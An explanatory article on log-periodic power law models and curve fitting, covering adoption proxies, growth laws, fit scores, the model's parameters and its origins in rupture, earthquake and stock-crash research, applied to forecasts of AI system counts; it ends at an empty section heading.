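# Log-periodic power law models for fitting and forecasting the growth of technologies

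## What does it mean to fit a curve to the growth of a technology?

The log-periodic power law (LPPL) is a formula for growth that speeds up towards a fixed date, with oscillations that become more frequent as the date approaches. Physicists developed it to model material failure, earthquakes and stock-market crashes. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) later applied it to a running total of notable AI systems, where it matched the past almost perfectly. How much we can conclude from such a close match is mostly a general question about curve fitting, and it also arises with far simpler formulas.

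Fitting a curve means choosing a formula with a few adjustable numbers, called parameters, and setting them so that the curve passes as close as possible to the data. Extending the curve past the last data point gives a forecast. Both the fit and the forecast depend on what is being counted, which is less obvious for technologies than it seems.

### Adoption and its proxies

The growth of a technology most naturally means adoption, or growth in the number of people or firms that use it. In *Time for a Change*, an essay on how innovations spread, Grübler calls this stage diffusion and distinguishes it from the earlier stages of invention and innovation. For nuclear power, the invention was Enrico Fermi's Chicago reactor, which showed that a controlled chain reaction was possible. The innovation came sixteen years later, in 1958, when a plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began to generate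 commercial power. Diffusion followed, and some forty years later more than a hundred reactors supplied about a fifth of American electricity.

Adoption is hard to measure because the result depends heavily on the question asked. In the survey reported in the economy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 88% of organisations used AI in 2025. The US Census Bureau asks firms more narrowly whether they used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks. From those answers, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* put the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work at 11% in late 2025. Generative AI had also been spreading for only about three years by then, so even a perfect annual survey would have produced only three or four data points to fit.

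Researchers therefore often use a proxy for adoption, usually the number of papers or patents, since those archives go back decades. AI publications in computer science rose from roughly 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024, according to the research chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. But a proxy can grow while the technology makes no progress. Grübler gives the example of the spark arrester, a device to stop wood-burning locomotives from setting fire to forests and towns. American inventors registered more than a thousand patents on it in the nineteenth century but never solved the problem, which ended only when diesel and electric engines replaced steam.

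The number of notable AI systems is another proxy, and the one that matters most for the LPPL. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026) gives yearly counts back to 1950, using a database that the research group Epoch AI maintains. Under the criteria in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if, for example, it has over 5,000 citations, improved on the state of the art, has more than a million monthly users or cost over a million dollars to train. Staff can also add models at their discretion. Coverage before 2010 is sparse, and a less prominent new model may take months to appear. The count does not rise when more people use a system already on the list.

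Such counts also change after publication. For 2025, the research chapter of the AI Index lists 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China, while the web summary of the same chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), lists 59 and 35.

A curve can be fitted to yearly counts or to cumulative counts, which are running totals of everything up to a date. The AI Index chapter lists 91 notable models for 2022, 119 for 2023, 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025. The cumulative counts from 2022 are 91, 210, 308 and 403. The yearly counts peak in 2023 and then fall, though the fall may shrink because Epoch AI keeps adding older models. A running total can never fall, so the slowdown appears in the cumulative counts only as a gentler slope, which is much harder to see.

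### Three shapes of growth

Write N for the quantity and dN/dt for its rate of change. The simplest growth law makes the rate proportional to the quantity itself:

dN/dt = rN

The solution is exponential growth, N = N₀e^(rt), where N₀ is the starting value. The quantity doubles at regular intervals of 0.693/r, for ever.

Logistic growth adds a brake that strengthens as N nears a ceiling K:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

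While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential. Growth is fastest at the midpoint, N = K/2, and then slows, which gives the curve its S-shape.

Hyperbolic growth goes the other way. The growth rate per unit, instead of staying constant or falling, rises with N:

dN/dt = rN^(1+δ), with δ greater than zero

Johansen and Sornette (2001) derive this equation from the logistic one in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. They let the ceiling rise with the population, because more people produce more technology, which raises the number of people the Earth can support. If the ceiling rises fast enough, it far exceeds the population, its slowing effect on growth becomes negligible, and the logistic equation reduces to the hyperbolic one.

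The solution takes two lines. Put everything with N on one side, so that N^(−1−δ) dN = r dt, and integrate from the starting value N₀ at time zero:

N^(−δ) = N₀^(−δ) − δrt

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at the time tc = 1/(δrN₀^δ). N^(−δ) can be zero only if N is infinite, so the curve goes to infinity on a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity. Near that date, the curve has the form N = [δr(tc − t)]^(−1/δ).

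With N₀ = 1, r = 0.1 per year and δ = 1, tc is 10 years and N = 10/(10 − t). The quantity reaches 2 after 5 years, 4 after 7.5, 8 after 8.75 and 16 after 9.375. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. In general, each doubling takes 2^(−δ) times as long as the last. This factor is 1 at δ = 0, where the doubling time is constant, and below 1 for any δ above zero. At δ = 0.1 the first doubling takes 6.7 years, close to the 6.9 years of the matching exponential, but the doubling times shrink by about 7% at every step and add up to 100 years.

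World population grew like this for a long time. According to Johansen and Sornette, it took 123 years (1804 to 1927) to go from one billion to two, and 47 years to go from two billion to four. Its growth rate then peaked around 1970, and nobody expects an infinite population. Johansen and Sornette interpret the singularity as a sign that the current regime must end somewhere near that date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) takes much the same view of models in which AI speeds up AI research, where a hyperbola can describe a period of history well and then fail before it reaches its asymptote.

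Ord also shows that growth can outpace every exponential without a singularity. The time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(N), where f(N) is the growth rate at size N, and there is a singularity only if that integral is finite. For f(N) = N log N the integral is infinite, and N grows as a double exponential. So evidence that a technology is growing faster than exponentially does not, by itself, show that there is a critical time. In a milder kind of singularity, N stays finite at tc and only its slope becomes infinite.

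### The usual tools for adoption

Forecasters of adoption have mostly preferred curves with a ceiling, since a market has only so many customers. The logistic curve came to them from population research. In 1962 the sociologist Everett Rogers described how innovations pass from a few innovators to early adopters, then to the majority and finally to laggards, and in 1969 Frank Bass turned that description into an equation. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give it as

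dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

where F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted. The parameter p measures adoption that owes nothing to other users, and q measures imitation. Set p to zero and the logistic equation comes back. Multiplying F by the size of the market gives cumulative adopters, an S-curve, while the number of new adopters per period traces a bell that peaks at time ln(q/p)/(p + q).

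These curves can work very well in hindsight. Grübler fitted a logistic curve to the length of the American canal network and estimated a ceiling of about 4,000 miles; the actual maximum, in 1851, was 4,053. Researchers then applied the same tools to proxies for adoption, such as patents. *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals* (2026) traces this step to Birgitte Andersen, who fitted logistic curves to cumulative patent stocks in the 1990s. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, found only a limited number of formal diffusion models for AI, including a Bass model of AI patents in the United States.

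### Scoring a fit

The gap between a data point and the curve at that date is called a residual. Least squares, the standard method, chooses the parameters that minimize the sum of the squared residuals (SSR). Squaring stops positive and negative gaps from cancelling and gives large gaps far more weight than small ones.

Two common scores measure how closely the curve fits the data. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the SSR to the sum of squared distances between the data and their average, so a perfect fit scores 1 and a flat line through the average scores 0. The mean absolute percentage error is the average size of the residuals, ignoring sign, with each expressed as a percentage of its data point.

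R² and mean absolute percentage error can disagree badly on data that grow a lot. Suppose the true values are 10, 100 and 1,000 and the curve gives 15, 95 and 1,000. R² is 0.9999, but the mean absolute percentage error is 18%, mostly because the curve is 50% too high at the first point. That miss barely lowers R², since 5 is tiny next to a spread of hundreds. A high R² is therefore easy to get on a cumulative series that has multiplied many times over.

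Neither score charges anything for complexity, and an extra parameter can only lower the SSR or leave it alone. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a charge. For n data points and k parameters, in the form that Jin and colleagues use,

AIC = n ln(SSR/n) + 2k

Lower is better, and only the difference between two curves on the same data means anything. With 60 data points, one more parameter pays for itself if it cuts the SSR by a little over 3%. That is lenient, and for short series it is too lenient, so statisticians add a correction:

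AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

The LPPL has seven parameters, so its correction is about 2 with 60 data points and 16 with 15. For a three-parameter logistic fitted to the same 15 points, the correction is only about 2.

The penalty for extra parameters discourages overfitting, which means matching random variation in past data so that the fit looks good but the forecast is poor. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass exactly through any ten yearly counts, giving an R² of 1. This perfect fit is no evidence that the polynomial describes the technology's growth, since it would fit ten random numbers just as exactly. Beyond the last point, the curve usually rises or falls steeply.

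### Why a good fit can forecast badly

All of these scores, including AIC, measure in-sample fit, which is how well the curve agrees with the data used to set its parameters. An out-of-sample forecast has to agree with data not used in the fit. The usual test is to hold out the last few years of data, fit the curve to the rest, and compare its forecast with the held-out years.

Simple curves need this test too. The table shows three curves that start at 10 and at first double every year. One is exponential, and the other two are logistic, with ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000.

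| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 39 |
| 4 | 160 | 158 | 139 |
| 6 | 640 | 602 | 393 |
| 8 | 2,560 | 2,040 | 721 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 5,062 | 912 |

Up to year 4, the logistic with the higher ceiling stays within 2% of the exponential. The logistic with the lower ceiling is at 139 by then, against 160 for the exponential, but an exponential fitted to it can have a lower growth rate. One that grows by 93% a year instead of 100% stays within 4% of the lower logistic at every yearly point from 0 to 4, and few real counts are accurate enough to reveal a gap of that size. By year 10, this exponential is at about 7,200 and the logistic is at 912. Data from before the midpoint therefore provide very little information about the ceiling, which is most of what a long-range forecaster wants to know.

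METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of software task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. It found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and its exponential fit had an R² of 0.98. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to 15 of the same models and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025, which had already passed. Their squared error was much lower than the exponential's, but the comparison is unfair because they had minimised errors in the task lengths themselves, while METR had minimised errors in their logarithms. They concede that past data alone cannot rule out either curve, and they offer theirs as a warning about fragile forecasts. Their data stopped in November 2025, but METR kept adding models until May 2026, as *On the estimation and validity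 of AI time horizons* (2026) notes, and those later points test the curves better than any in-sample score.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) did run the hidden-data test, fitting a Bass curve to 33 quarters of home solar adoption and checking it against the next five. The curve's forecasts were off by 47% on average, compared with 16% for the study's best model, which works from individual households' decisions. The study attributes the Bass curve's error to adoption still being at an early stage, before it had taken on the S-shape. The fitted parameters support this explanation. With p = 0.0005 and q = 0.046, the formula for the peak places it about 96 quarters from the start, nearly three times the length of the record used for the fit.

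## What is the log-periodic power law, and what does each parameter do?

Four of the LPPL's seven parameters define a power law in the time left before the critical date, and the other three add oscillations to it.

### A power law in the time left

Near its singularity, a hyperbola is a constant multiplied by a negative power of tc − t, the time left. Johansen and Sornette make this more flexible by adding a constant and letting the exponent take other values:

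N(t) = A + B(tc − t)^m

If the exponent m is negative and B is positive, N becomes infinite at the critical time tc. The curve N = 10/(10 − t) is an example, with A = 0, B = 10, m = −1 and tc = 10. When m is negative, A is the level of the curve in the distant past, where (tc − t)^m is close to zero. Johansen and Sornette fitted the formula to world population from the year 0 to 1998 and got an exponent of about −1.9, an A of about zero and a critical time of about 2078.

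An exponent between 0 and 1 gives a quite different curve. The power now shrinks to zero as tc approaches, so N ends at A, which is a finite value. B has to be negative, or N would sink towards A instead of rising to it. The slope of the curve is

dN/dt = −Bm(tc − t)^(m−1)

and because m − 1 is negative, the slope becomes infinite at tc. For a cumulative count, the slope is the number of new items per year. The yearly additions therefore follow a hyperbola to infinity, but their sum stays finite because the very high rates last for so short a time.

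With A = 1,000, B = −100, m = 0.5 and tc = 2040, the count is about 106 in 1960, 368 in 2000, 684 in 2030, 900 in 2039 and 1,000 in 2040. It grows by 5.6 items a year in 1960 and 15.8 a year in 2030, and the final year adds 100, which is the size of B. Geraskin and Fantazzini (2011), in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know about Log Periodic Power Laws*, also define B as the increase over the last unit of time before tc, provided the ripple is negligible.

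Simple growth laws can produce curves of this kind. One example, from Johansen and Sornette, is dp/dt = p²/(1 − tp). If p starts at 1, it climbs to e (about 2.72) at time 1/e (about 0.37), where its slope becomes infinite. Near that time, p follows a power law with m = 0.5.

At m = 1 the curve is a straight line, and above 1 it flattens out as it nears tc. For stock-market bubbles, *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2011) keeps m between 0 and 1, because a negative exponent would mean an infinite price and an exponent above 1 a decelerating one. Fits to real data can still give an m above 1. *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (Lei, Sornette and colleagues, 2025) uses the LPPL to forecast the next eruption of an undersea volcano off Oregon, and accepts exponents up to 2. It treats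 a value above 1 as a sign that no singularity is in sight, so the fitted tc marks only the end of a period for which it can make no meaningful forecast.

The formula gives no values after tc, because the time left is then negative and a negative number has no real logarithm. Filimonov and Sornette (2011), in *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model*, add that the new regime after tc could begin with a large crash or just a change in the average growth rate. So if an LPPL fitted to a technology gives a tc of 2040, the curve does not forecast whether 2041 will bring a decline, a plateau or a new wave of growth.

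### Where the ripple comes from

To get the ripple, Johansen and Sornette replace the exponent m with a complex number, m + iω, where i is the square root of −1. Any positive number x raised to the power iω equals e^(iω ln x), and Euler's formula splits this into a cosine and a sine:

x^(m+iω) = x^m [cos(ω ln x) + i sin(ω ln x)]

A population or a count of AI systems has no imaginary part, so only the real part, x^m cos(ω ln x), is of any use. Put x = tc − t, multiply by a constant, add the result to the plain power law, and the full LPPL appears:

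N(t) = A + B(tc − t)^m [1 + C cos(ω ln(tc − t) + φ)]

C is the size of the ripple as a fraction of the power-law term. The phase φ shifts the ripple along the time axis. It appears because the multiplying constant can be a complex number. Many papers multiply out the bracket, so their C is B times the C used here.

The cosine contains the logarithm of the time left, where an ordinary wave would contain the time itself. It completes a cycle whenever ω ln(tc − t) changes by 2π, which happens each time the time left shrinks by the factor

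λ = exp(2π/ω)

The ripples are equally spaced in the logarithm of the time left until tc, which is why the model is called "log-periodic". In calendar time, they get closer together as tc approaches.

When Johansen and Sornette added the ripple to the fit to world population, the best solution they found had m ≈ −1.4 and ω ≈ 6.3. The critical time moved from 2078 to 2056, and the typical error fell to about a quarter of its former size. Some improvement was certain because the formula had gained three parameters, and they say the better fit does not prove the formula correct. They trust the new date because ripples constrain tc. *Crashes as Critical Points*, by Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette, makes the same case for stock prices: accelerating ripples are much easier to see in noisy data than a plain power law, so a fit can follow them and extrapolate to the point where they converge. This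 works only if the ripples are real and not noise.

### Patterns that repeat only at certain magnifications

The complex exponent, which produces the cosine in the formula, has a physical interpretation. In a plain power law, halving the time left always multiplies the distance between N and A by the same factor, whether 80 years remain or 8. A graph of that distance therefore has the same shape at any magnification, provided the vertical scale is adjusted to match. Physicists call this scale invariance.

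Sornette (1998), in *Discrete scale invariance and complex dimensions*, describes a weaker form of scale invariance called discrete scale invariance, in which a pattern repeats only when magnified by a particular number λ, or by λ², λ³ and so on. His example is the Cantor set, which is made by removing the middle third of a line, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. When the set is magnified by 3, its left-hand third looks exactly like the original, but no part of it matches when it is magnified by 1.5.

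The number of separate pieces visible doubles whenever the magnification reaches another power of 3, and stays the same in between. Plotted against magnification, this number forms a staircase that oscillates around a power law with exponent log 2/log 3, about 0.63. The steps are equally spaced in the logarithm of the magnification. Sornette writes the staircase as a power law times a repeating function of that logarithm. If he keeps only the first wave in that function, he gets a power law with a log-periodic cosine, as in the LPPL.

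The same reasoning gives the value of ω. If multiplying x by λ always multiplies some quantity by k, a power x^α can describe that quantity only if λ^α = k. One solution is α = ln k/ln λ. Because e^(2πi) = 1, adding 2πi/ln λ to α leaves λ^α unchanged, so the exponent can also have an imaginary part of 2π/ln λ. This imaginary part is ω, and rearranging ω = 2π/ln λ gives the formula for λ above.

Adding 2πi/ln λ twice or three times works just as well and gives faster ripples, at 2ω and 3ω. Sornette argues that these are usually much weaker, which is why the standard LPPL has only one cosine. In *Evidence of a Worldwide Stock Market Log-Periodic Anti-Bubble Since Mid-2000*, however, Zhou and Sornette added a second ripple at 2ω because they had found a strong one in the S&P 500 share index.

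Discrete scale invariance also occurs in nature. *What is dimension?* (2016) gives the example of the Efimov effect in quantum mechanics, in which three particles can bind together at a series of sizes, each larger than the last by the same factor. Finding log-periodic ripples in a series does not show that a critical time is coming, because many systems far from any critical point have them too, as Sornette and Johansen point out in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*.

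### The spacing and size of the ripples

Suppose tc = 2040 and ω = 8, so λ = exp(2π/8), or about 2.19. If a ripple peaks in 1960, 80 years before tc, the next peak comes 80/2.19 = 36.5 years before tc, in mid-2003. Dividing by λ twice more puts the following peaks 16.6 and 7.6 years before tc, in 2023 and 2032. Infinitely many more peaks fit into the last eight years before tc, though yearly data could show only the first one or two. The AI data of Jin and colleagues, which run from 1950 to 2023, would contain just over two full ripples.

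A larger ω puts the ripples closer together. At ω = 13 the scaling ratio is 1.62, and the peak in 1960 is followed by others near 1991, 2010, 2021 and 2028. At ω = 2.24 the ratio is 16.5, and the next peak comes in 2035. Sornette and Johansen rejected another researcher's fit to the 1987 stock-market crash partly because its ω was 2.24.

Filimonov and Sornette give usual ranges of 6 to 13 for ω and 0.1 to 0.9 for m. A higher ω would make the oscillations fit noise in the data, while a lower one would make them blend into the trend. Both ranges come from a compilation of past market bubbles, and there is no obvious reason they should apply to counts of technologies.

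The phase φ sets where in the cycle the curve is at a given date. Changing φ can move the first peak from 1960 to 1970, but the distances from successive peaks to tc still shrink by the factor λ. Values from 0 to 2π cover every possibility. The value of φ means little on its own because it depends on the unit of time. With ω = 8, switching from years to months lowers φ by 8 ln 12, or 19.9, without moving the curve. Zhou and Sornette note that a suitable unit eliminates φ.

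Geraskin and Fantazzini say that A, B, C and φ carry no structural information. That leaves tc, m and ω as the parameters worth comparing between bubbles. For a technology, A also matters because, when m is between 0 and 1, it is the forecast total at the critical time.

The table shows the earlier example, where A = 1,000, B = −100 and m = 0.5, with a ripple of C = 0.06 added. Its rows alternate between dates when the ripple raises the curve most, relative to the power-law term, and dates when it lowers the curve most.

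| Year | Power law alone | With the ripple | Average added per year since the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960.0 | 106 | 159 | |
| 1986.0 | 265 | 221 | 2.4 |
| 2003.5 | 396 | 432 | 12.0 |
| 2015.4 | 504 | 474 | 3.5 |
| 2023.4 | 592 | 617 | 17.8 |
| 2028.8 | 665 | 645 | 5.2 |
| 2032.4 | 725 | 741 | 26.4 |

Because the count never falls, the peaks show up as fast growth followed by near-stagnation, in a cycle that keeps getting shorter.

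### Fitting a count or its logarithm

The left-hand side of the formula can be the count N or its logarithm, ln N, and the choice changes what the exponent m means. If the formula describes N, m = 1 gives linear growth, and m between 0 and 1 gives faster-than-linear growth. If it describes ln N, m = 1 gives exponential growth, and m between 0 and 1 gives faster-than-exponential growth.

In the example without the ripple, yearly additions rise throughout, but the percentage growth rate falls from 5.3% in 1960 to 2% in 2015, then takes until 2039 to reach 5.6%. An LPPL with m = 0.5 can therefore fit a raw count closely even if the count has grown more slowly than an exponential for most of its history.

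Taking logarithms also gives the sparse early years far more weight in the fit. Least squares on the raw count is mainly sensitive to the recent years, when the numbers are large. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 1 system to 2 is as big as a rise from 200 to 400.

In finance, the formula is normally written for the logarithm of the price, as in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), which examines whether AI is in a financial bubble. But researchers have often fitted the raw price instead, as Brée and Joseph note in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law mode* (2010). The justification is that a crash may wipe out a share of the price above fundamental value, rather than a share of the whole price. This argument does not help to choose between N and ln N for a technology, because a cumulative count cannot crash.

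Outside finance, researchers fit either the raw values or their logarithms, depending on the data. Lei and colleagues fit the raw height of the seafloor and a running total of earthquake activity. Johansen and Sornette used the raw figures for world population, but took logarithms of economic output and share indices, mainly to reduce the effect of inflation.

### When the curve never falls

A cumulative count cannot fall, but an LPPL with a large enough ripple can. To find the limit, write x for the time left and θ for ω ln x + φ, and differentiate the formula with respect to time:

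dN/dt = −Bx^(m−1) [m + C(m cos θ − ω sin θ)]

The expression m cos θ − ω sin θ is a single wave that swings between −√(m² + ω²) and +√(m² + ω²). The ripple can therefore raise or lower the square bracket by at most |C|√(m² + ω²). When m is positive and B negative, the curve never falls if the bracket never drops below zero. When m is negative and B positive, the bracket must never rise above zero. Both cases lead to the same condition:

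|C|√(m² + ω²) ≤ |m|

With m = 0.5 and ω = 8, the square root is 8.02 and C can be at most 0.062. The ripple in the table, with C = 0.06, is just within this limit. It changes the power-law term by only up to 6%, but makes the speed of growth vary between 4% and 196% of the trend. At C = 0.1, the count would shrink during part of every cycle.

The limit is higher when m is far from zero and the ripples are slow. In Johansen and Sornette's population fit, C is about −0.08 in the notation used here, well within the limit of 0.22, so their curve rises all the way to tc.

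The same inequality is also used in finance, where Graf v. Bothmer and Meister derived it in *Predicting critical crashes?* from the requirement that the risk of a crash cannot be negative. Filimonov and Sornette list a simpler rule for this purpose, |C| < 1, but it does not guarantee that the curve never falls.

Many published market fits break the condition. Brée and Joseph found that the fitted curves often slope downwards for part of the time. Sornette and colleagues accept this and suggest that such bubbles may be of a different type. That explanation is at least possible for prices, but not for a cumulative count, which can never fall.

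## Where did the model come from, and does its reasoning carry over to technology?

The LPPL began as a way to predict when pressure tanks would burst. Researchers later added an economic argument for why stock prices should follow the formula. That argument relies on the risk of a crash and how investors respond to it, neither of which applies to a count of AI systems or papers. Other proposed mechanisms work without prices, but most do not produce ripples that shorten by a constant factor.

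### Tanks, earthquakes and the 1987 crash

*Universal Log-Periodic Correction to Renormalization Group Scaling for Rupture Stress Prediction* (Anifrani, Le Floc'h and colleagues, 1995) applies the formula to spherical high-pressure tanks made of fibres in a binding material. As the pressure rises, fibres snap and small cracks open long before the tank fails, and sensors can pick up the sound. The researchers raised the stress at a constant rate and fitted the formula to the sound recorded up to 15 to 20% below the failure stress, which they could then predict to within about 5%. Their version uses stress in place of time, which makes little difference when stress rises steadily.

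Anifrani and colleagues treated the bursting of a tank as similar to a critical point, a state in which a small local event can affect the whole system. When a fibre snaps, its load shifts to its neighbours. At low pressure the neighbours usually hold, but close to failure one break can set off many others. Physical quantities typically follow power laws near a critical point, and the team used a power law with a complex exponent, which adds the ripple.

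The physicist Didier Sornette, who worked on the tank study, also applied the idea to earthquakes. Sornette and Sammis (1995), in *Complex Critical Exponents from Renormalization Group Theory of Earthquakes*, fitted the formula to a running total called the cumulative Benioff strain, to which each earthquake adds the square root of the energy it released. They attributed the ripples to the way rock breaks, in bursts separated by quiet spells. Their main example was the Loma Prieta earthquake, which struck northern California in October 1989. Working after the event, they fitted a plain power law to the earlier earthquakes and estimated a date of 1990.3, give or take 4.1 years. Adding the ripples changed the estimate to 1989.9, give or take 0.8 years.

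Sornette later helped show that this evidence was weak. In *Re-examination of log-periodicity observed in the seismic precursors*, Huang, Saleur and Sornette generated 300 artificial sequences of events that followed the same power law without a ripple, and computed a running total for each. Ripples as regular as the real ones often appeared by chance, so they concluded that the Loma Prieta ripples could not be distinguished from noise. A cumulative count of AI systems is also a running total, so it could show chance ripples too. The 1995 paper also made one real forecast, of an earthquake in part of the Aleutian Islands around 1996. The largest one there had a magnitude of 6.6, while earlier researchers had expected 7.5 to 8.5 for that zone.

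Two groups then independently applied the formula to the stock-market crash of October 1987. The crash was a good candidate for a critical point, since 19 of 23 major markets fell by more than 20% that month and nobody had found a clear cause. In *Stock market crashes, Precursors and Replicas*, Sornette, Johansen and Bouchaud fitted the S&P 500 share index from July 1985 onwards. A plain power law fitted only about 10% better than exponential growth, as measured by the variance of the residuals. The LPPL cut that variance to less than a third and put tc within a few days of the crash, again in hindsight. They measured λ over half a ripple and got 1.5 to 1.7, which corresponds to about 2.3 to 2.9 for a full ripple. Other crashes and earthquakes gave similar values, which they took as a sign that the ratio might be universal.

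*Discrete Scaling in Stock Markets Before Crashes*, by Feigenbaum and Freund, applies an idea from earthquake research to share prices. Other researchers had reported log-periodic ripples in the chloride content of mineral water near Kobe, Japan, over the 20 months before the 1995 earthquake there. Feigenbaum and Freund replaced the chloride data with a share index and fitted the formula to the years before the crashes of 1929, 1962 and 1987. They used the actual crash dates as input, so the fits don't test whether the formula could have predicted the crashes. As a check, they fitted the calm years from 1991 to 1994 and found almost no ripple, with C at 0.0006 compared with 0.014 or more before the crashes.

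Their results for 1987 also cast doubt on a universal ratio. They got ω = 8.06 from data for 1986 and 1987, but 12.94 from data for 1980 to 1987. The same crash therefore has a λ of 2.18 or 1.63, depending on where the data start.

Jin and colleagues cite a variant of the model by Drożdż and colleagues, *Log-periodic self-similarity* (2003). In a later paper on this approach, *Prediction oriented variant of financial log-periodicity*, Drożdż, Grümmer and colleagues set λ to 2 and look for the same pattern on every time scale, with short bubbles inside longer ones. They also use the absolute value of the cosine, which makes half of its smooth turning points sharp. *Complex Systems* (2009) likewise puts λ at about 2 for financial markets. Setting λ to 2 in advance fixes ω at 9.06, which makes the curve less able to fit noise. But the value 2, like the usual range for ω, comes from share prices.

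### From imitation to a formula for prices

The early papers on crashes relied mainly on the analogy with physics. *Crashes as Critical Points*, by Johansen and colleagues, gives an economic reason for prices to follow the LPPL. It considers an asset that pays no dividends, so any price above zero is a bubble. Some traders are rational and know the risk of a crash. The others, called noise traders, tend to copy the people they know.

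At any moment a noise trader is in one of two states, such as buying (+1) or selling (−1). The state of trader i is

s_i = sign(K Σ s_j + σε_i)

where the sum covers the trader's neighbours in a social network, and ε_i is a random number that stands for private whims. K is the strength of imitation and σ the strength of the whims. If three of a trader's four neighbours are buying and one is selling, the sum is 2, and the trader buys unless the private term is below −2K.

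When K is small compared with σ, buyers and sellers roughly cancel out. As K rises towards a critical value Kc, ever larger groups agree, and a slight outside influence can tip most of the market one way. Physicists had already studied a closely related model for magnets, in which atoms line up with their neighbours. On a square grid, the sensitivity to outside influence grows in proportion to (Kc − K)^(−7/4) and becomes infinite at Kc.

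A crash happens when a large group of traders sells at once. Johansen and colleagues describe the danger with a hazard rate h, the probability of a crash per unit of time if none has happened yet. They assume that K drifts smoothly towards Kc and reaches it at tc, so that Kc − K is roughly proportional to the time left. They then assume that the hazard rate rises in the same general way as the sensitivity:

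h(t) = B′(tc − t)^(m−1), with m between 0 and 1

The next step connects this risk to the price. Suppose that a crash would wipe out a fraction κ of the price. Rational traders hold the asset only if its growth makes up for the expected loss, so as long as there is no crash the price must grow at the rate κh. If a crash would cost 20% and has a 1% chance of happening each month, the price has to rise by 0.2% a month. At a 10% chance, it has to rise by 2% a month. Since the growth rate of the price is the slope of its logarithm,

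d(ln p)/dt = κh(t)

and integrating gives

ln p(t) = ln p_c − (κB′/m)(tc − t)^m

where p_c is the price at tc. This is the plain power law for the logarithm of the price, with A = ln p_c and B = −κB′/m, which explains why B is negative. It also gives a further reason to keep m above zero. If m were zero or less, a crash before tc would be certain, so rational traders would sell early and the bubble could not form. With m between 0 and 1, there is always some chance of reaching tc without a crash, so tc is only the most likely date for one.

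There is no ripple yet, because a square grid does not produce one. To get it, Johansen and colleagues use a network with a hierarchy. Start with two traders joined by a link and replace the link with a diamond, which has the original traders at opposite corners and two new traders at the other corners. Then replace each of the diamond's four links with a smaller diamond, and so on. After five rounds there are 684 traders. Most of them have only two neighbours, but the original two have 32 each. The network loosely resembles a real market, which ranges from small investors to pension funds and whole currency blocs. Because it repeats the same pattern at each level, it can have a complex critical exponent, and the hazard rate becomes

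h(t) = (tc − t)^(m−1) [B′ + C′ cos(ω ln(tc − t) + φ′)]

Integrating this as before gives the full LPPL for the logarithm of the price, and the limit on C keeps the hazard rate from going below zero.

### The disputed premises

Johansen and colleagues say they do not know what drives K, the strength of imitation. The critical time exists only because they assume that K keeps rising until it reaches the critical value Kc. If K levelled off just below Kc, the market would be volatile for a while but there would be no singularity.

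The physics suggests a power law, but its exponent is also an assumption. If the hazard rate grew exactly like the sensitivity on the square grid, its exponent would be −7/4, m would be −0.75, and the price would become infinite. Johansen and colleagues avoid this by not requiring the hazard rate to match the sensitivity exactly, and they choose the range for m on economic grounds.

The ripple depends on the choice of network. According to *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, a critical examination of the model, the hazard rate is log-periodic if the network has discrete scale invariance, which the diamond network has by design. Johansen and colleagues claim only that many social structures are roughly hierarchical, not that real markets are strict hierarchies. Yan, Woodard and Sornette (2010), in *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial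 Markets*, offer a second explanation, that the ripples come from competition between trend followers and investors who trade on an asset's underlying value. So even a clear ripple in prices would not show which mechanism produced it.

Critics have also questioned the model's assumption of rational traders. If a visible pattern preceded crashes, clever investors should be able to make unlimited profits from it, and their trading would presumably destroy it. *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, a follow-up to the critical examination, describes the rational trader as an answer to this objection. Such a trader already knows the risk of a crash and cannot profit from the pattern, because the extra growth only compensates for that risk. This compensation is also the model's only link between crash risk and price.

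That link is hard to reconcile with the downward-sloping fits that Brée and Joseph found, because a falling curve would imply a negative risk. Brée and Joseph therefore argued that compensation cannot be the mechanism in many published cases, and Sornette and colleagues called this argument "well taken and convincing". Sornette and colleagues also limit the model to crashes that grow out of a bubble. Of 49 extreme price falls that Johansen and Sornette had identified in various markets, 22 were due to outside events, which the model cannot anticipate.

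Chang and Feigenbaum tested the model on returns, the changes in price from one period to the next, instead of on prices. Geraskin and Fantazzini report that a model without log-periodic ripples did better. The Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette model adds a random walk to the smooth LPPL path, and this walk can carry the price further from the path over time. A curve that fits the price closely may therefore be following the random walk. This is a serious objection to the ripples even in finance, where the model has its strongest theoretical support.

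### What is left when there is no price

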